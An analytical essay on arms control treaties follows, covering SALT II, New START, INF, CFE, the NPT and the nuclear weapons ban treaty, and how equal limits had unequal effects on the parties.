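The Soviet Union was 104 over the first total and the United States was 117 under it. Lowering the total to 2,250 required the Soviet Union to scrap 254 in all, about a tenth of its force, and the United States to scrap 33. Because the count included weapons in storage, either side could make part of its cuts by destroying weapons it had already retired.

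Neither country was over a sublimit, but the sublimits affected what each could build. To use all 1,320 places, a country needed at least 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles, since it could have only 1,200 MIRVed missiles. To reach 1,200 MIRVed missiles, it needed at least 380 on submarines, since it could have only 820 on land.

The sublimits were the same for both countries but suited American forces better. The United States already had 496 MIRVed submarine missiles and was developing the cruise missiles, while the Soviet Union had 144 such submarine missiles and no bombers of the required kind. The Soviet Union could add 212 MIRVed missiles on land, where it was strongest, but it could use the rest of its allowance only in areas where the United States was ahead.

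The rule for counting cruise-missile bombers was also a compromise. A counting rule defines how a treaty converts real objects into counted units, and this one counted a bomber with up to 20 cruise missiles as one unit. The 120 bombers could therefore carry up to 2,400 cruise missiles. This met Dobrynin's complaint only in part, because the treaty now limited the bombers but still counted far fewer units than weapons.

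The Backfire stayed outside the totals. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber the range to strike the United States, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could have built almost 200 more by the end of 1985, when the treaty was due to expire. Schlesinger had regarded the aircraft as a political problem because the Pentagon judged that it was designed mainly for targets closer to the Soviet Union.

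The treaty's preamble endorses "the principle of equality and equal security". Moscow usually cited "equal security" when it sought compensation for forward-based systems. Cordell Hull used nearly the same phrase in 1934 to defend a larger American navy. The preamble left both sides free to keep arguing about what equal security required.

Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the treaty never came into force, so the Soviet Union was never legally required to make its larger cut. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each government said it would comply as long as the other did. President Reagan kept to this arrangement until May 1986, when he accused Moscow of violations and abandoned the SALT limits. But he said the United States would not deploy more launchers and bombers than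 the Soviet Union unless the threat changed significantly.

### Heavy missiles and the payload dispute

Only the Soviet Union had modern heavy missiles. American negotiating instructions in 1973 would have limited it to 313 of them, while the figure usually given for SALT II is 308. The treaty contains neither number, because banning the same things for both countries was enough to preserve the difference. Neither country could build new fixed land-based launchers, convert light launchers into heavy ones, or deploy mobile heavy launchers. The Soviet Union could therefore keep and modernise its heavy missiles, while the United States could not acquire any.

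Each heavy missile counted as one toward the total. The Soviet Union had tested its newest, the SS-18, with ten warheads, so 308 of them could carry 3,080. The United States had 550 land-based Minuteman III missiles and promised to put no more than three warheads on each, or 1,650 in all.

Schlesinger had been warning about this since 1974. He told the National Security Council that the SS-18 had eight times the throw weight of a Minuteman III. He argued that if the Soviet Union combined that payload with MIRVs and better accuracy, a surprise attack could destroy all but about 100 of the American land-based missiles. Equal numbers of launchers would not prevent such an attack.

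Kissinger and William Colby, the director of Central Intelligence, replied that American submarines and bombers would survive such an attack and could retaliate. Schlesinger answered that the land missiles gave a president his best options for a limited strike, so losing them would matter even if the United States could still destroy Soviet cities. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs had called the attack "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the Soviet missiles of that time. Jan Lodal of Kissinger's staff added that throw weight was only one measure of strength, and that the United States led in accuracy, warheads and bombers.

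An equal ceiling on throw weight would have dealt with the complaint but been just as unequal in effect. Early in 1974 officials considered options that would limit each side's MIRVed land missiles to a total of 1.3 million pounds of payload, exactly what the planned American force of 550 Minuteman IIIs could lift. On Schlesinger's ratio, about 69 heavy missiles would have used up the Soviet allowance. The Soviet Union rejected equal MIRVed throw weight at a summit that summer.

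Schlesinger himself was less alarmed after Vladivostok. He told Ford that limits on throw weight would have been better, but that the accord left the United States free to increase its own with the planned M-X missile. SALT II kept part of that freedom by allowing each side one new type of light missile. This missile could be as heavy as the Soviet SS-19, the heaviest light missile in service, so the United States could narrow the gap in throw weight but could not match the SS-18.

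The critics were right that the launcher totals hid a real Soviet advantage. It is much less clear whether the Soviets could have used it, because a Soviet leader would have had to attack the silos knowing that the American submarines would survive.

### How sublimits shrink freedom to mix

By December 1987 the two countries were negotiating limits on warheads. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, met in Washington the day after their leaders signed the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meeting records an argument about whether an equal sublimit was really equal.

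Their draft gave each side 6,000 warheads. Within this total, the United States wanted a limit of 4,800 on ballistic missile warheads, while the Soviet Union wanted 5,100. The draft also applied a sublimit of 3,300 to land-based missiles and to submarine missiles. Nitze wanted to delete the reference to submarines "so that there would be freedom to mix".

The table shows what each version would allow a country that used all 4,800 missile warheads.

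| Where the 3,300 sublimit applies | Warheads on land | Warheads on submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 to 4,800 | 0 to 4,800 |
| Land only (Nitze's version) | 0 to 3,300 | 1,500 to 4,800 |
| Land and submarines | 1,500 to 3,300 | 1,500 to 3,300 |

Nitze's version of the sublimit would have let the United States put all its missile warheads on submarines, where it was strong, but would have stopped the Soviet Union from putting all of its own on land. Akhromeyev suggested removing the sublimit. He conceded that the Americans might be right in formal legal terms, since the sublimit would bind both sides, but said that it would in practice be a Soviet concession because the two sides' forces were so different.

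He also said that the Soviet Union would not exceed 3,300 warheads on land in any event, so he was objecting to the principle rather than the number. Ronald Lehman, another American negotiator, replied that the Soviet Union should then have no difficulty agreeing, and that the SALT agreements had used sublimits too. Nitze added that the treaty would force changes on American forces as well.

At the same meeting, Akhromeyev offered to issue a unilateral statement recording the Soviet Union's earlier agreement to halve its throw weight. The Americans wanted the treaty to limit both sides equally, at the reduced Soviet level. Akhromeyev agreed, although only the Soviet Union would have to cut its throw weight to meet the limit.

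Weapons on bombers were harder to count than warheads on missiles. A missile's warheads stay on it, but Lehman pointed out that a bomber's load of weapons, equipment and fuel can change from day to day. The Americans proposed counting every cruise-missile bomber as carrying six missiles, even though some could carry up to 20. Akhromeyev objected that this would help the United States more, because American bombers could use bases closer to their targets and carry more missiles, while Soviet bombers had to fly from home and back and needed the weight for fuel.

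### New START and the bomber that counts as one

New START went further and counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. Nitze wrote that a B-52 could carry up to 20 cruise missiles. At that load, 40 bombers would carry 800 weapons but count as 40 toward the limit of 1,550. The rule applied to both countries but gave the larger discount to whichever had more bombers and could load them more heavily.

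New START dropped the SALT II sublimits and did not limit throw weight. Each country could divide its limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers as it liked. In 2011 Russia was already below this limit and the one on deployed warheads, while the United States was above both.

Russia had room for 179 more vehicles but only 13 more counted warheads, which made its spare vehicle allowance less useful. It already had 1,537 counted warheads on 521 vehicles, or about three each, compared with about two each for the United States. To arm 179 new vehicles, it would have had to take warheads off its existing missiles.

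The bomber rule offered a partial way around this. Russia could have used its last 13 places for 13 new bombers, which would have carried 78 weapons at six cruise missiles each. The United States could also have shifted weapons from missiles to bombers to stay within the warhead limit, but each added bomber would have made it harder to get down to 700 vehicles.

New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement treaty in force, which ended its ceilings and counting rules. The two countries had already stopped their regular exchanges of data on their forces. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped providing its figures, and the United States then withheld its own. The two governments could still limit themselves by parallel promises, as they did under the unratified SALT II, but either could withdraw its promise at any time.

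Expiry also changed the value of having few warheads on each missile. Akhromeyev warned in 1987 that a country could gain a breakout capability, the ability to exceed a treaty limit quickly or secretly, by testing a missile with more warheads than it deployed on it. In 2011 the United States had more missiles and bombers than Russia, with fewer counted warheads on each. If that pattern lasted until 2026, and the missiles had room for more warheads, the United States could add them faster than Russia could.

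## Equal end points, unequal cuts: the INF and CFE treaties

While American and Soviet negotiators argued over launchers, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, spent fifteen years in Vienna negotiating troop limits. NATO wanted equal ceilings and the Pact wanted equal cuts, so both proposals were equal on paper.

### Equal cuts or equal ceilings

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), which opened on 30 October 1973, dealt with troops in Central Europe, where NATO believed the Warsaw Pact had more. NATO wanted a common ceiling on ground forces, for instance 700,000 soldiers on each side, according to a declassified American paper released by the CIA. The Pact proposed that both sides cut by the same number or the same percentage. It had even objected to the word "balanced" in the title, which suggested that the larger side should cut more.

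Suppose, with invented figures, that the West has 800,000 soldiers and the East has 950,000.

| Proposal | West's cut | East's cut | West keeps | East keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 700,000 each | 100,000 | 250,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Cut of 100,000 each | 100,000 | 100,000 | 700,000 | 850,000 |
| Cut of 12.5 percent each | 100,000 | 118,750 | 700,000 | 831,250 |

The West ends with 700,000 soldiers under all three methods. The East's lead disappears under the ceiling, stays at 19 percent if both sides cut by the same percentage, and grows to 21 percent if both cut the same number of soldiers.

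The alliances also disagreed about how many soldiers the East had, which matters under a common ceiling. If the ceiling were 700,000 and the East declared 800,000 soldiers where the West counted 950,000, the East could withdraw 100,000 and report that it had reached the limit. The West would count 850,000 and call it a violation. With an equal cut of 100,000, the two sides would only need to agree on how many soldiers had left.

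In February 1988 the Federation of American Scientists reported that the talks were still deadlocked over the initial troop data and verification. Bluth, a scholar of Soviet military policy, uses newly available archives to describe how the Eastern side tried to keep its advantages while constraining West German forces. He also finds that Soviet military leaders saw the balance shifting toward the West in the 1980s, so they may not have thought their lead was safe.

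MBFR ended in February 1989 without a treaty. A few days earlier, the Pact had published its own figures, which it said showed "rough parity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. A senior European diplomat told the newspaper that NATO had once wanted a statistical baseline but now cared more about agreeing on limits and ways to verify them. This shift made the old quarrel over data less important, because inspectors can check what remains even if the two sides never agree on what was there before.

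The new talks would also count weapons instead of soldiers. *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, had argued that MBFR should never have focused on manpower, since tanks and aircraft were more destabilising. The Pact's own figures showed that it had a huge lead in all three categories of land equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. An equal ceiling on tanks would therefore require far larger cuts in the East than in the West.

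### Zero for both

The INF Treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, signed by President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev on 8 December 1987, had already avoided the choice between equal cuts and equal ceilings by setting the limit at zero. A ceiling of zero is also a 100 percent cut for both sides, so it satisfied both NATO's formula and one of the Pact's.

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave the two countries three years to destroy them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the totals destroyed at 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union therefore destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States, or about 2.2 for every American one.

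At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev had been heading for a limit above zero. The Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021) describes ceilings of 100 warheads, none of them in Europe. The main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads, so this would have allowed 33 SS-20s against 100 American missiles with one warhead each. Inspectors would also have had to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones. With the limit at zero, any missile they found would be a violation, and neither country had an unused allowance to fill later.

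Moscow had a good military reason to accept the unequal cuts. Because of geography, the United States gave up weapons that threatened the Soviet homeland, while the Soviet Union gave up weapons that mostly threatened American allies. Moscow had failed in the SALT talks to get compensation for American weapons based near its borders, but now it got rid of one type of them.

This doesn't explain the Soviet losses in Asia. About a third of the Soviet missiles were east of the Urals, including 162 SS-20s that threatened China, and China gave up nothing in return.

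The Soviet Union was also short of money. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, Gorbachev began further military cuts in 1988 without asking the United States to match them, partly because he was committed to reform and partly because the economy could no longer sustain the armed forces. He may therefore not have needed equal wording to accept the INF Treaty, although it probably made the treaty easier to defend at home.

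### Equal ceilings for two alliances

The talks that replaced MBFR opened in Vienna on 9 March 1989. Both alliances had approved a mandate to eliminate "disparities" that threatened stability, so the Pact had already given up on preserving the existing ratio. Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990.

The CFE treaty divided its members into two groups, 16 from NATO and six from the Warsaw Pact, and gave both groups the same ceilings for the area from the Atlantic to the Urals. The table uses declarations made at signature, as reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*.

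| Weapon | Ceiling for each group | NATO held | Pact held | NATO's cut | Pact's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 | 5,949 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 | 4,631 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 | 2,334 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 | 0 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 | 0 | 0 |

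The Pact had to destroy 34,665 weapons, about 31 percent of its total. NATO's cuts came to 12,914, or 15 percent of its total, including some that members chose to make below their ceilings. Most of NATO's cuts were to equipment from the former East German army, a Pact force whose weapons were counted as NATO's after Germany united in October 1990.

NATO could also have added 861 combat aircraft and 264 attack helicopters. The treaty did not limit warships, an important American strength.

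A further rule, which negotiators called the "sufficiency rule", capped any single country's share of the total for both groups at about a third. William Waldegrave, a British minister, had told Parliament in March 1990 that the West had 30 percent in mind (Hansard, 1990). On a total of 40,000 tanks, this would have allowed the Soviet Union 12,000. The final limit was 13,300. The caps on aircraft and helicopters were looser still, at about 38 percent.

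The rule applied to all 22 states, but the State Department told senators in its report accompanying the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991) that "in practice, this restriction will affect only the Soviet Union". Soviet forces in the treaty area had historically been far above the limits on everything except attack helicopters.

To reduce its losses, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, far more than the whole Pact then had to destroy. The transfer broke no rule because the treaty had not yet been signed, but it made the Eastern cuts much smaller than they would have been a year or two earlier. The United States could also keep as many tanks as it liked at home, but it would have to ship them across the Atlantic to use them in Europe.

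Moscow also reassigned some weapons to naval infantry, coastal defence and missile forces, and claimed that the treaty did not cover those units. Several governments refused to ratify until the dispute was over. In June 1991 the Soviet Union promised to offset the naval and coastal weapons with further cuts and to destroy 14,500 of the weapons it had moved east of the Urals. Other governments could not inspect the destruction there, and Russia later missed the 1995 deadline.

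### When one of the two groups disappeared

The Warsaw Pact ceased to exist as a military alliance on 31 March 1991, before the CFE treaty took effect. The treaty still divided Europe into the groups of 1990, each allowed 20,000 tanks. The division mattered because the Eastern group's limit covered both the Soviet Union, which would keep 13,150 tanks, and its allies, which would keep 6,850, according to figures published at signature (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

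All of those allies, or the states that succeeded them, later joined NATO. If we move their allowance of 6,850 tanks to NATO's side, the equal limits of 1990 become 26,850 against 13,150, a ratio of about two to one. The change for Russia was even greater, because the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 and Russia had to share the Soviet allowance with Ukraine, Belarus and other new states. In November 1995 Russia had 5,492 tanks in the treaty area, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

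Western forces were shrinking too. The number of US treaty-limited weapons in Europe fell from 12,846 in July 1992 to 4,718 in November 1995. The Federation attributes much of the decline on both sides to economic and political causes outside the treaty. The change in alliances therefore affected the ratio of weapons permitted more clearly than the ratio of weapons held. But a Russian planner would have had to consider the forces NATO could legally build up to, as well as those it already had.

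### A limit on moving tanks at home

The treaty also limited where each group could put its weapons. Article V allowed each group 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured combat vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces in active units in the "flank zone", on the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. For NATO, the zone covered Iceland, Norway, Greece and part of Turkey. For the Pact, it covered Romania, Bulgaria and four Soviet military districts, including Leningrad and the North Caucasus.

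The CFE treaty allowed each group 20,000 tanks overall and 15,300 in the inner zone, and the flank limit of 4,700 was the difference, according to the official analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*. Without flank limits, the analysis explains, a group could in theory have concentrated all its weapons on the flanks.

The rule used the same numbers for both groups but affected their members differently. Each Western European country lay in a single zone, so France could keep its tanks anywhere in France, while Soviet territory ran across several zones. President Clinton defended limits on where countries could place equipment within their own territory, describing them as "unique to CFE" in the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997).

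When the Soviet Union broke up, six of its successor states had to share its flank allowance. A table from the Federation of American Scientists lists limits of 700 active tanks and 580 active armoured vehicles for Russia's two flank districts. Bulgaria, which lay wholly in the flank zone, could have 1,475 tanks and 2,000 armoured vehicles. Russia could keep more in storage, but those weapons would be less useful in a sudden crisis.

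In June 1993 Pavel Grachev, the Russian defence minister, demanded a revision that would exempt 400 tanks, 2,420 armoured vehicles and 820 artillery pieces so that he could field another mechanised division. The war in Chechnya, in the North Caucasus, later made the limits even harder to meet. By the deadline in November 1995, Russia had met its overall limits but not its flank limits.

NATO governments did not accept all of Russia's claims about its security needs, but they agreed that the new borders and the low limit on armoured vehicles raised legitimate questions. In May 1996 the treaty's members agreed on a revision. The table compares Russia's combined limits on active and stored weapons across the original flank zone. The figures are from Walkling's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*.

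| Russian limit in the original zone | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| From May 1996 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| From May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |

The May 1996 figures matched the holdings Russia had reported that January, which included more than three times as many armoured vehicles as its original limit allowed. The negotiators kept the old numbers for the flank zone but made the zone smaller, removing areas including, according to The Independent, Pskov in the north and Volgograd, Krasnodar and Rostov in the south. This let NATO say that the flank limits were unchanged and let Russia keep most of its extra weapons where they were.

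Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine feared, with reason, that Moscow would use the revision to justify keeping forces on their territory or to claim part of their allowances. The US Senate approved the revision in May 1997 only after adding conditions to protect the four countries. Senator Joseph Biden asked whether the administration had sold out the Caucasus "in order to get Poland in" to NATO.

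### The adapted treaty and the troops in Georgia and Moldova

In Istanbul in November 1999, the parties agreed to replace the two groups' limits with separate limits for each country. The adapted treaty would also have let new members join. *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation* (Hollis, 2007) explains that Russia made political commitments at the same meeting, including a commitment to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO members delayed ratification until Russia met those commitments. Russia ratified the adapted treaty in 2004, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Would Re-Write or Kill CFE Treaty*, but the treaty never came into force.

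President Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation in the CFE treaty on 13 July 2007. *Statement Issued by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2007) called the 1990 treaty "hopelessly outdated" because it was based on two opposed alliances. It said that enlargement had put NATO members' combined weapons over the limits set for the alliance in 1990, especially on the flanks. It also said that the limits on weapons in different parts of Russia hindered the fight against terrorism.

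Russia had a strong case about the group limits. The 1990 ceilings balanced two alliances, but one had since dissolved and the other had taken in its members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined NATO without joining the treaty, so it set no limits on forces in those countries. The adapted treaty, which NATO members were refusing to ratify, would have allowed them to join. NATO had also accepted in 1996 that some of Russia's complaints about the flanks were reasonable.

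Western governments replied that Russia wanted the benefits of a bargain it had not kept. NATO (2007) said it wanted the adapted treaty in force as soon as possible, but insisted on "all remaining commitments" from Istanbul. Russia objected to this link. The promises on Georgia and Moldova were political, so it could argue that the adapted treaty did not depend on them.

But Article IV of the original treaty already barred parties from stationing forces on another party's territory without its agreement. In 1997 the US Senate found that Russian forces were on other parties' territory without their full consent. Georgia and Moldova were parties to the treaty, so NATO would have been asking them to accept new limits while one of their existing rights went unprotected.

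The Western reply therefore explains why NATO withheld ratification, but it doesn't address the complaint about numbers. Russia could have withdrawn its remaining troops to test whether NATO would then ratify. NATO could have ratified the new limits and pressed for the withdrawal separately, though it would have lost its main leverage. Neither side gave way, so the 1990 group limits stayed in place long after they had stopped reflecting any real balance.

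The suspension took effect in December 2007, and from then on Russia treated itself as free of the limits and inspections. It stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015, and its withdrawal became final on 7 November 2023. In *On the reaction of Western States to Russia's withdrawal from the Treaty*, the Russian delegate Zhdanova (2023) called Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's pending admission "the last straw". Both countries had applied after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Russia itself did much to cause this enlargement.

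The Czech Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2023) cited the invasion and what it called Russia's long non-compliance. On the day Russia left, NATO members announced they would suspend the treaty as well. According to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023), they considered it unacceptable to keep complying while Russia did not.

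## A promise to disarm in exchange for restraint: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the CFE treaty, which gave two alliances the same numerical limits, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gave two groups of states different duties. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five states could keep nuclear weapons, and every other party promised never to make or acquire them. The treaty is formally unequal, yet it has 191 parties, nearly all of them barred from having nuclear weapons. The drafters softened the inequality by using a date to define the favoured group, giving every party the same right to civilian nuclear energy, and adding a promise to disarm.

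### Two classes defined by a date

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that definition. The article names three of them, but only as the governments that keep the treaty's official documents.

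The cutoff date had passed 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could hurry to qualify. India, which tested its first device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. The definition applies only "for the purposes of this Treaty", so a government can accept the category without conceding that the five deserve a higher rank elsewhere.

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
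|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | May not transfer them or help others to make them | May not receive, make or otherwise acquire them |
| Inspections (Article III) | No duty to accept them | Must accept them on all peaceful nuclear material |
| Civilian nuclear energy (Article IV) | Equal right | Equal right |
| Disarmament talks (Article VI) | Must pursue them | Must pursue them |
| Amendments (Article VIII) | Each has a veto | Only members of the nuclear inspectorate's board have one |
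| Withdrawal (Article X) | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

The inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the checks it carries out under Article III are known as safeguards.

Article IV does the most to make the treaty look even-handed. It protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". The word "inalienable" implies that states already had this right and were not receiving it as a favour from the five nuclear-weapon states. But parties must exercise the right in conformity with Articles I and II, and the article does not mention uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Parties have argued ever since about how far the right extends.

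The drafters also offered some compensation. Parties able to help others with civilian nuclear technology must cooperate in doing so, and Article V promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs.

### What Article VI requires

Article VI is a single sentence that binds "each of the Parties", so Ireland owes the same duty as the United States, although Ireland has no nuclear weapons. The parties undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith", which means they can't refuse to talk or talk only for show, but they don't have to reach an agreement.

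The negotiations have to cover an end to the nuclear arms race, nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would also abolish most conventional forces. The only reference to time, "at an early date", applies to ending the arms race, not to nuclear disarmament.

A nuclear power can argue that it need not give up its warheads until all countries give up their conventional weapons too. The preamble partly supports this argument, because it refers to eliminating nuclear arsenals "pursuant to" a treaty on general disarmament. But Article VI lists nuclear disarmament and general disarmament as separate subjects, which suggests that the first need not wait for the second.

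Article III required non-nuclear states to start negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty taking effect, and to bring them into force within 18 months of starting. But Article VI, on disarmament, has no timetable, no numbers and no inspectors.

The non-nuclear states had to press for even this promise. Washington and Moscow had set up a disarmament committee, and between 1959 and 1967 the UN General Assembly repeatedly urged it to give priority to a non-proliferation treaty, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented the committee with matching drafts that dealt with disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and other non-nuclear states wanted a binding article, and the draft of January 1968 included one.

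They had some bargaining power, because the treaty could not take effect until forty states besides the three depositaries had ratified it. It would also have been of little use without the countries most able to build a bomb.

Several of those countries were not satisfied. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, as recorded in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA lists India, Brazil and Argentina among the abstainers. France also abstained, although the treaty put it in the favoured group.

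### A duty to talk or a duty to disarm

In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the hardest part of the question. They then turned to Article VI, which the Assembly had not asked about. All of them, including judges from the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" disarmament negotiations. The UN's summary of the court's opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), describes a duty to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament.

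This reading gives the promise some value, since a state that only had to negotiate could talk for decades without scrapping a warhead. But the words "bring to a conclusion" are not in Article VI, and no state can conclude a negotiation alone. If talks fail, it is hard to tell which party has broken the duty. The court's opinion was also advisory and therefore not binding.

The opposite extreme is the view that Article VI expresses little more than a hope. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) quotes the American delegation at that year's review conference as saying, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Rauf, a former IAEA official and a severe critic of the nuclear powers, replies that Article VI is a clear legal obligation.

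The text supports him on this point. The parties "undertake" to negotiate in Article VI just as they "undertake" not to spread or acquire weapons in Articles I and II. If the verb creates no real duty for the United States, Iran could claim the same for itself.

Read most literally, the treaty requires serious negotiation but does not guarantee a result. Even by that standard, the two largest nuclear powers were doing badly in 2026. New START expired in February. In May they were not negotiating a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

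### A vote that could be used once

Article VI set no deadline for disarmament, so the non-nuclear states had to find other ways to press for it. Article VIII provided for a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, and let a majority of parties call another every five years after that.

Article X gave the non-nuclear states stronger leverage. Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, the parties would decide by simple majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not choose to end it, and the nuclear states had no veto. If the majority had chosen a fixed period of, say, 25 years, the nuclear states might have had to seek another extension in 2020, when the other parties could have weighed their record on disarmament.

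On 11 May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. In return, the non-nuclear states obtained a stronger review process, a list of disarmament aims that included a test ban by 1996, and a resolution on the Middle East. The resolution called for a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction and for Israel, which has never joined the NPT, to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors. Rauf calls the resolution essential to winning over the Arab states and writes that none of its demands had been met 31 years later.

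The non-nuclear states carried out their side of this bargain immediately, giving up a vote they could use only once in return for promises from the nuclear states. The change in voting rules also mattered. A majority could have withheld indefinite extension in 1995, but review conferences decide by consensus, which, as MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* points out, in effect gives every state a veto. A majority therefore cannot force a disarmament commitment through a review conference.

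The reviews still produced some strong language. In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps, including, as Rauf quotes it, an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 they adopted a 64-point action plan. Rauf regards the undertaking as a legal commitment, which is debatable because the conference documents are not amendments to the treaty. The table of contents in the United Nations' *Summary records and list of participants* (2010) lists the results of the 2010 review as "conclusions and recommendations".

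No review conference has agreed on a substantive document since. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

### The ban that nuclear states refused to join

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has no cut-off date and no favoured class of states. No party may develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Parties also may not let another state station them on their territory, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

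The prohibition treaty sets the limit at zero for everyone, as the INF Treaty did for medium-range missiles. But the INF Treaty worked because both countries that had the missiles signed it. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has joined the prohibition treaty, and Rauf reports that none has attended its meetings even as an observer.

The nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Non-nuclear members of the NPT had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the new treaty's ban on possession required nothing more of them. Its ban on hosting other countries' nuclear weapons would burden Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Turkey, where the United States keeps about 100 bombs,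 but those countries have not joined.

The treaty's value to its members is therefore mainly political. They can point to a legal text that bans the weapons outright and does not make abolition conditional on general disarmament or an easing of international tensions. Ronald Lamola, foreign minister of South Africa, which presided over the conference, rejected the idea that "rising global tensions justify delaying disarmament" (Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026)). France, the treaty's sharpest critic, argues that it weakens deterrence and endangers European security.

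Joining the TPNW doesn't release a state from the NPT, though some NPT supporters might worry that the newer treaty would draw states away. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that governments at the November conference insisted that the TPNW complements the NPT.

### Whether the pledge keeps other states from arming

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in May 2026 that the five nuclear states were "simply wrong" to assume that others would keep their promises if they did not keep their own. UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* reports this as an appeal to those governments. She cited no evidence that other states' restraint depends on disarmament.

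According to Rauf, NATO governments argue that Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons of their own because the United States has promised to defend them, and that they might build some if it withdrew the promise. On this view, the disarmament pledge does little to explain their restraint.

These claims are hard to test against each other. International tension leads nuclear states to build more weapons and also makes their neighbours feel less safe. If a non-nuclear state then becomes less cooperative, the cause may be the broken pledge or fear. A good study would have to compare countries that face similar threats and have similar guarantees but respond to different disarmament records. This is difficult because all parties to the NPT see the same record at the same time.

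The history of the reviews counts against the simplest version of Nakamitsu's claim. In 1985 the parties reached consensus even though nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq four years earlier. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) credits the United States and the Soviet Union, which set aside their differences to protect the treaty. In 2026 the world had far fewer warheads, about 12,000, but the conference failed. Cooperation between the great powers seems to have mattered more than the size of their arsenals, though a review document is only one measure of support.

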